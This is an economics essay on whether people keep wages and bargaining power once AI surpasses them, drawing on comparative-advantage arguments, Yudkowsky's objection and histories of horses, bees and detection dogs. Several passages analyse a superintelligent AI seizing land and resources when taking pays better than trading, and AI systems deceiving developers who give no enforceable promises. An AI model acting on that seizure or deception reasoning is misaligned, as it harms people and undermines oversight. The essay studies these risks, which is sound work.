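Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. He reasoned that something, such as the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AI systems, so their time will go to the most valuable work. For example, suppose an AI could write 10,000 reports an hour instead of 100 but could still make only 2 repairs. Each repair would then mean giving up 5,000 reports instead of 50, so it would be worth paying a person far more than before to do the repairs. When Smith republished the essay two years later, he stressed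 that he had called this outcome possible, not certain.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that most work uses materials as well as time, which the simple example leaves out. Suppose each repair needs a part worth 200 reports, the AI never spoils one, and a person spoils one in four. The person then ruins one part for every three successful repairs, which wastes parts worth about 67 reports per repair. This is more than the whole gain of 49, so the AI would lose by having the person make the repair even for free. The essay makes the same point about surgery and delivery vans, where a mistake costs much more than the worker's time. It also warns that the jobs left to people might change faster than anyone could retrain.

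One reader of the essay replied that AI time could be so expensive that customers would have to accept lower-quality human work. This is plausible for serving food, where a mistake does little harm. It is less plausible for surgery, unless the only alternative to a human surgeon is no surgeon.

Barnett (2025) is more pessimistic in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arguing that AI systems would greatly increase the supply of labour. If land, machinery and other inputs did not grow as fast, each additional worker would add less to output. Human workers would earn no more than the AI systems that could replace them. Barnett acknowledges that wages rose through two centuries of automation, but machines in that period couldn't do everything a worker did.

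Restrepo's model appears to imply the opposite, since he proves that total wages end up higher than before AI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always leave the AI economy and produce as people did before, for the same wages as then. A competitive economy maximizes output, so these workers would stay only if they produced at least as much inside it as outside. Their combined wages must therefore be at least as high as before, although some individuals may earn less.

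But people who leave the AI economy still need land and energy. Restrepo says his argument fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources such as these, because the group would have to outbid AI companies for them. In the example, if demand from data centres raised the cost of food and rent from 100 reports a day to 500, even the best price in the table wouldn't cover it. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also shows that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, but tenants would not receive the income from land.

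Low wages don't have to mean poverty if people have other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if it drives wages below subsistence, because people also earn money from investments. Their essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in a hopeful forecast. Many people own few investments and would depend on government payments funded by taxing those who own more. Investment income and government payments both require someone to protect property and enforce the law after most people's work has lost its value.

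### When taking beats trading

The bargaining so far has assumed that the AI leaves the person alone if they can't agree. Suppose instead that it would seize the person's workshop. The workshop is worth 30 reports to either side, and the AI would lose 10 in the fight, so without a deal the AI gains 20 and the person loses 30. If they split the benefit of a deal evenly, the price is half a report per repair. The person accepts less than the repair costs to make because losing the workshop would be worse.

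A weaker party can do even worse if the stronger one has a more valuable use for its resources. If the AI could use the workshop's site for a data centre worth 200 reports, seizing it would gain the AI 190 after losses from the fight, while trading for a repair could gain it at most 49. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this objection to hopes based on comparative advantage. People use land, energy and sunlight, and a superintelligence might get more from these than from anything people could make for it.

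With secure property rights, the same situation can end well. The site is worth 30 to the person and 200 to the AI, so the AI could buy it at any price in between, and splitting the gain evenly would pay the person 115. Whether the person gets 115 or loses everything depends on what happens if they refuse to sell.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that the AI would lose a lot by fighting. If it lost 170 reports in the fight instead of 10, it would gain 30 by seizing the site, less than the 40 it would gain by trading 10 for a repair. The ability to resist therefore helps people in a negotiation even if they have nothing to sell. But the AI may overtake people in this ability too. An AI that had far surpassed people in strategy and security might lose little by fighting, which is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind.

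Another reply is that AI systems would need property and contract law for dealing with one another, and might not want to undermine it by robbing people. The history of North America gives some reason for doubt, because it shows that a legal system can protect the strong from one another without protecting everyone else. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from Native hunters for about two centuries, and Native nations had considerable bargaining power while the buyers depended on them. As the animals became scarcer and settlers more numerous, the demand for land outgrew the demand for skins. In 1823, the Supreme Court ruled that Native nations could not validly sell land to private buyers, which in effect left the federal government as the only lawful buyer. In the 1830s, the government forced most of the southeastern nations to move west. Settlers' land titles remained fairly secure throughout.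 The loss of trade was only one cause, since disease and wars between empires also weakened the Native nations.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein emphasize repeated trade more. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they describe people and advanced AI systems as in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would be better off in peace but each has a reason to attack first in case the other does. They propose giving AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. The two sides could then start with small trades, and as trade grew, each would lose more future business by attacking.

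Whether the AI gains more by taking the workshop or by trading depends on how much more trade it expects. If taking the workshop brings a one-time gain of 60 reports and each hour of trade brings 40, the AI does better to take it when only one hour of trade is left. If the AI expects two more hours, trade is worth 80 reports, so the AI does better to wait.

Repeated trade doesn't protect people if an AI could take a resource that produces more every hour than the trade does. If a data centre on the site would earn the AI 60 reports an hour and trade would earn it 40, then the longer the AI expected the relationship to last, the more it would gain by ending it early. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore protects people best when their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Yudkowsky objects that human work won't be worth that much to a sufficiently advanced AI.

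### Skills that are about to expire

Repeated dealing protects the person less if both sides know when it will end. Suppose everyone knows that in ten hours a new machine will make the person's repairs worthless. In the tenth hour, the AI has no future trade to protect, so it takes the workshop. The person can foresee this and would sell or hide the tools before then. The AI can foresee that too, so it has a reason to take the workshop in the ninth hour. The same reasoning applies to every earlier hour, so trade may break down at once, even though the skill would still be useful for ten hours.

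An uncertain end date prevents this. If there is always a chance that the AI will need repairs in the next hour, there is always future trade to lose. With a gain of 40 an hour and a workshop worth 60, trade is better if that chance is above one in three. People also cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. In experiments with a known last round, they often keep cooperating until close to the end.

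However, an uncertain end protects the person only while the skill lasts. Suppose the AI, or the company that owns it, promises the person a pension in return for cheap repairs today. Once the repairs are worthless, it gains nothing by paying. The promise is therefore worth little unless someone would enforce it at that point.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used similar reasoning to explain why elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the right to vote. The poor could threaten a revolution only at certain moments. Elites couldn't credibly promise to share wealth later, because the threat would have passed by then. Extending the vote gave the poor some power while they could still demand it, and the vote was harder to take back than a promise.

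Workers with an expiring skill could likewise ask for payment in advance, shares in the company or a say in its decisions. None of these is completely safe, since a powerful enough party could ignore votes and confiscate shares, but all are better than an unenforced promise. The best time to ask is while the skill is still a bottleneck. In the kind of job Gans and Goldfarb describe, that is when the machine has taken over every other task.

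That time may end suddenly. Restrepo compares two ways the economy could reach full automation. If computing power is the limit, wages change gradually, because firms automate a task only when they have enough computers to make it worthwhile. If knowing how to automate is the limit, the wage for a skill drops sharply on the day AI learns the last task that requires that skill. Workers in the second case might be earning their highest pay the day before and have no time to renegotiate.

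A party that expects to weaken also has a reason to fight early. This applies to people who expect AI to overtake them and is part of what makes Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma dangerous.

### AI systems as the weaker party

For now, people have the stronger bargaining position. AI systems outperform them at many tasks, but people own the computers and decide which systems run. A language model has almost no outside option, since it can't lawfully leave its developer and sell its work elsewhere. If the two can't agree, the developer retrains it or switches it off. If several companies offer similar models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, and the developer keeps whatever is left.

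An AI system's skills also lose their market value quickly, because a successor usually arrives within months. A developer that promised a model something in return for honest work would have little commercial reason to keep the promise after replacing the model. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give AI systems a way to enforce such promises, and so a reason to bargain with people instead of deceiving them.

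This reasoning requires only that AI systems pursue goals and respond to what they expect to happen, not that they have feelings. Whether people would owe them anything beyond keeping a bargain is a separate moral question. Contracts with AI systems also pose practical difficulties. A court would have to decide whether a thousand copies of a model are one party or a thousand, and a developer that can retrain a model can change the payment the model seeks.

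## What happened to working animals

A plough horse, like a language model, can't sell its work elsewhere. People have owned working animals for thousands of years, so we have a long record of how these animals fare while their skills are useful. Horses, honeybees and detection dogs are good cases to compare because machines have replaced horses almost completely and the other two much less.

### Horses and mules

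The first powerful machines gave horses more work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a new railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. But horses still had to haul goods to and from the stations, so trains complemented horses overall even though they replaced them on long journeys. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

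The internal combustion engine could also replace horses on short journeys and in fields. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report (Csorba, 1959). Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from 246,000 to 4.69 million, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), which cites the 1954 farm census.

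| Period | Fall in horses and mules | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 to 1940 | 44% | 3% |
| 1940 to 1950 | 46% | 6% |
| 1950 to 1958 | 57% | 10% |

The decline sped up as tractors improved. Even in 1940, most farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Small cotton and tobacco farms kept their mules longest, because they had too little land to justify buying a tractor. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them fewer than ten days a year.

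Farmers replaced their horses with tractors, although tractors never became better than horses at everything. A horse can step over a ditch, find its own way home and reproduce. But tractors were better at the jobs that had justified the expense of keeping horses.

The essay uses an example to explain why horses were replaced even though they had a comparative advantage to the end. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. On a farm with three acres to plough each day, having the horse plough one of them frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day. A farmer who spends $1.20 a day on the horse is better off without it.

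Feed got cheaper as the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. In a reply to a reader, the essayist suggests that other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, probably did not fall in the same way.

Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment. In 1940, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food equaled 6% of the drop in their population on farms. By 1956 it was 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's figures add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered between 1940 and 1958. Most of the decline therefore probably came from farmers not breeding replacements.

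The number of horses later recovered somewhat. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* cites an industry estimate of 9.2 million in 2003. Unlike the census, this estimate includes horses that don't live on farms. Most of the remaining jobs, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse.

### Leontief's comparison with workers

The economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming. In a newsletter article from the same year, which Conversable Economist (2016) quotes, he pointed out that a farmer couldn't put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses fewer oats. He thought wage cuts would likewise delay automation only for a time.

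Leontief also noticed that output per horse can rise even as horses do less of the work. If a district harvests 1,000 tons of grain with 100 horses, and later harvests the same amount with 10 horses and some tractors, output per horse rises from 10 tons to 100. Output per worker, a common statistic, can rise for the same reason just before an industry stops needing workers.

His forecast of steadily rising unemployment was wrong. The American rate was above 10% when he published an essay on the subject in September 1982, but it fell to 5.5% or lower several times in the following decades. According to Conversable Economist, he was closer to the truth about inequality, which did increase.

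The failed forecast is weaker evidence against the comparison than it seems. Anyone who predicted in 1831 that steam would make horses obsolete was also wrong for 70 years, because steam engines could do only some of a horse's work. Computers, likewise, may have been able to do only some of an office worker's job. What happened to horses later is a warning about machines that can do nearly all of a worker's tasks, which the computers of Leontief's time could not do.

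### Honeybees

Farmers still pay for the work of honeybees. Many crops produce more fruit when insects carry pollen between their flowers, and some produce none without them, so growers rent hives during bloom. In 2025, almond growers paid an average of $209 per colony for 1.63 million colonies, or $341 million in total, according to USDA's *Cost of Pollination* (2026). The report's regional totals for all crops add up to about $408 million, so almonds accounted for more than four-fifths of the spending. Growers of other crops, including apples, blueberries, cherries, cranberries and melons, paid about $75 per colony on average.

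California's almond trees need so many bees that beekeepers bring hives from across the country each February. *Buzzing Toward Sustainability* (Yeh, Brown and Goodrich, 2025) cites an estimate that pollinating all of the state's almonds in 2024 required the equivalent of 99% of the bee colonies in the United States. Growers pay beekeepers a pollination fee, and the beekeepers spend part of it on transport and on extra feed to rouse the bees early from their winter rest.

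Bees have not become safer as their work has become more valuable. Commercial beekeepers lost an average of 62% of their colonies in early 2025, and researchers had not identified a specific cause. The fee that beekeepers with surviving colonies received for pollinating almonds rose 15% that year, probably in part because hives were scarce.

Machines haven't replaced bees in orchards on any large scale. Several companies have developed equipment that blows stored pollen onto trees or shakes greenhouse flowers, but almond growers still rented more than 1.5 million bee colonies. Robots as small as a bee can't yet carry their own batteries. In Dutch and Belgian greenhouses, workers pollinated tomatoes by hand with vibrating wands until the late 1980s, when growers switched to boxes of bumblebees because they were cheaper.

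A bigger threat to the bees' work comes from almond varieties that can fertilise themselves and need fewer hives. As growers planted more of them, the share of almond acreage with paid pollination fell from 95% in 2016 to 78% in 2023, although drought and low almond prices also contributed. The new trees reduce the need for bees without being able to do what bees do, so a skill can lose market value even when nothing has matched it.

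### Detection dogs

Dogs are still more reliable than electronic noses for many kinds of search, and governments want more of them. *Working Dogs* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 5,159 dogs in federally run programmes in February 2022 and another 421 under contractors. Most programmes used dogs to find explosives or drugs. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, had the largest programme, with 1,097 dogs. It still had more than 1,000 at the end of 2025 (TSA, 2025).

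Buying and training one dog costs about $65,000 to $85,000. About 85% of the dogs the Air Force buys for the U.S. military come from breeders in Germany or the Netherlands, and buyers compete for them. In AVMA's *Hunting for detection dogs as demand spikes*, a veterinarian complains that Saudi Arabia pays more and gets better dogs. Police Magazine quotes an American Kennel Club estimate that the United States is short of up to 5,000 detection dogs a year. The club promotes American breeding, so it has an interest in a high figure. 5,000 is also nearly as many dogs as the federal government used in 2022.

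High demand and a high price haven't guaranteed good treatment. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Military Working Dog Program’s Management of Canine Welfare* (2026) examined military dogs that were not in training, because dogs in training generally got enough exercise and company. Mordowanec (2026), in *DOD IG*, reports that 230 such dogs at the main base in Texas were supposed to get five hours of activity a day, but staff walked them for about 10 minutes, at most four times a week. The inspectors also linked four deaths from pneumonia to poor housing. Task & Purpose's *Conditions in kennels for military working dogs led to 4 deaths* adds that 10 of the 12 bases inspected had unsatisfactory kennels.

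The neglected dogs were waiting for a posting, were on medical hold, or had failed their training. Their owner had paid a lot for many of them but had no immediate use for them. Retired dogs have had similar problems. GAO reports that the Army once gave 13 dogs to a private company that abandoned them at a kennel, and that two charities later reunited most of them with their former handlers.

### Value without bargaining power

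In the repair example, the person's share of the gain from trade depends on being able to refuse. Horses, bees and dogs can be stubborn, but they can't turn down an offer or go to work for someone else. The owner negotiates with the customer over the animals' work and can charge more if it becomes more valuable. Security Magazine lists as one advantage of a dog that it "will never ask its handler for a raise". A wild honeyguide is in a stronger position because it can stop leading hunters to nests if it gets too little wax.

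Owners can also breed more animals when the price rises. In 2025, a small starter colony of bees cost $130, according to USDA, which is less than an almond grower paid to rent a full-strength colony for one season. Breeding good detection dogs takes longer. One university programme produces about 60 puppies a year, which its staff told Fox Business was too few to make much difference (*United States is short on bomb-sniffing dogs*). Breeders receive the high price until supply catches up and the price falls. In both cases, the main effect of a valuable skill is that people breed more animals that have it.

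The number of working animals can therefore rise while their treatment gets worse, or fall while it improves. More hives don't mean better lives for bees, and a horse kept for riding may live better than one of the 26 million that pulled ploughs and carts. Owners have a reason to keep a useful animal healthy, but only to the extent that its health affects its work and replacing it would be expensive. All 40 of the federal dog programmes had a policy on routine veterinary care, but only 17 had one on rest and working hours, and 22 had one on abuse and neglect.

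The ability to reason and talk doesn't ensure that workers keep what they earn if the law treats them as property. In the 1830s, Frederick Douglass, then enslaved in Baltimore, worked in the shipyards for up to $1.50 a day. He negotiated his own pay but had to hand it over each Saturday to the man who claimed to own him. In 1838 he escaped to the North and kept his wages. His skill was the same in both places, so the difference in what he kept came from the law and his ability to leave.

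### What people have that horses lacked

Leontief (1979) did not think workers had to share the fate of horses. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, because they can reason and vote. People can also negotiate, organise and own property. Some of these advantages would survive better than others if most people's work lost its value.

People would probably lose the power to negotiate over wages first, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer that doesn't need the strikers' work. Unions would be weaker for the same reason, though people could still organise protests, boycotts and political parties.

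Property can become more valuable even as work becomes less so. Leontief's example is a prosperous Iowa farm family in the early 1980s. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 to 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Now they worked much less and probably earned no more in wages, but they lived far better because they owned the tractors and received the income from them.

Conversable Economist points out that this example leaves out the neighbours. Farming's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over those fifty years, so about nine in ten of the families nearby had left the land. They could find other jobs, but that might not be possible if AI could do those jobs too, and ownership protects only people who already own enough.

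The right to vote protects more people, because it doesn't depend on what they earn or own. Retired people no longer sell their work, but they vote in large numbers, and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. However, taxes on people who still work fund many of those pensions, and no democracy has yet had to support a population whose work was mostly unnecessary.

Countries with large oil revenues are a partial test. Some political scientists argue that rulers who don't depend on taxes have less reason to listen to their citizens, but others dispute the evidence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that voters are safer if they have rights before the new income arrives. But Norway's government still relies on Norwegian soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse an unlawful order. If machines did those jobs,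 a government that lost an election could more easily ignore the result.

Affection doesn't depend on economic value. It is why many farmers let their old horses live, and why people keep horses today. The Amish still farm with horses by choice, and one reader of the essay on horses joked that this makes them an "aligned superintelligence" from a horse's point of view. But the horses did nothing to secure that choice, and most other farmers bought tractors.
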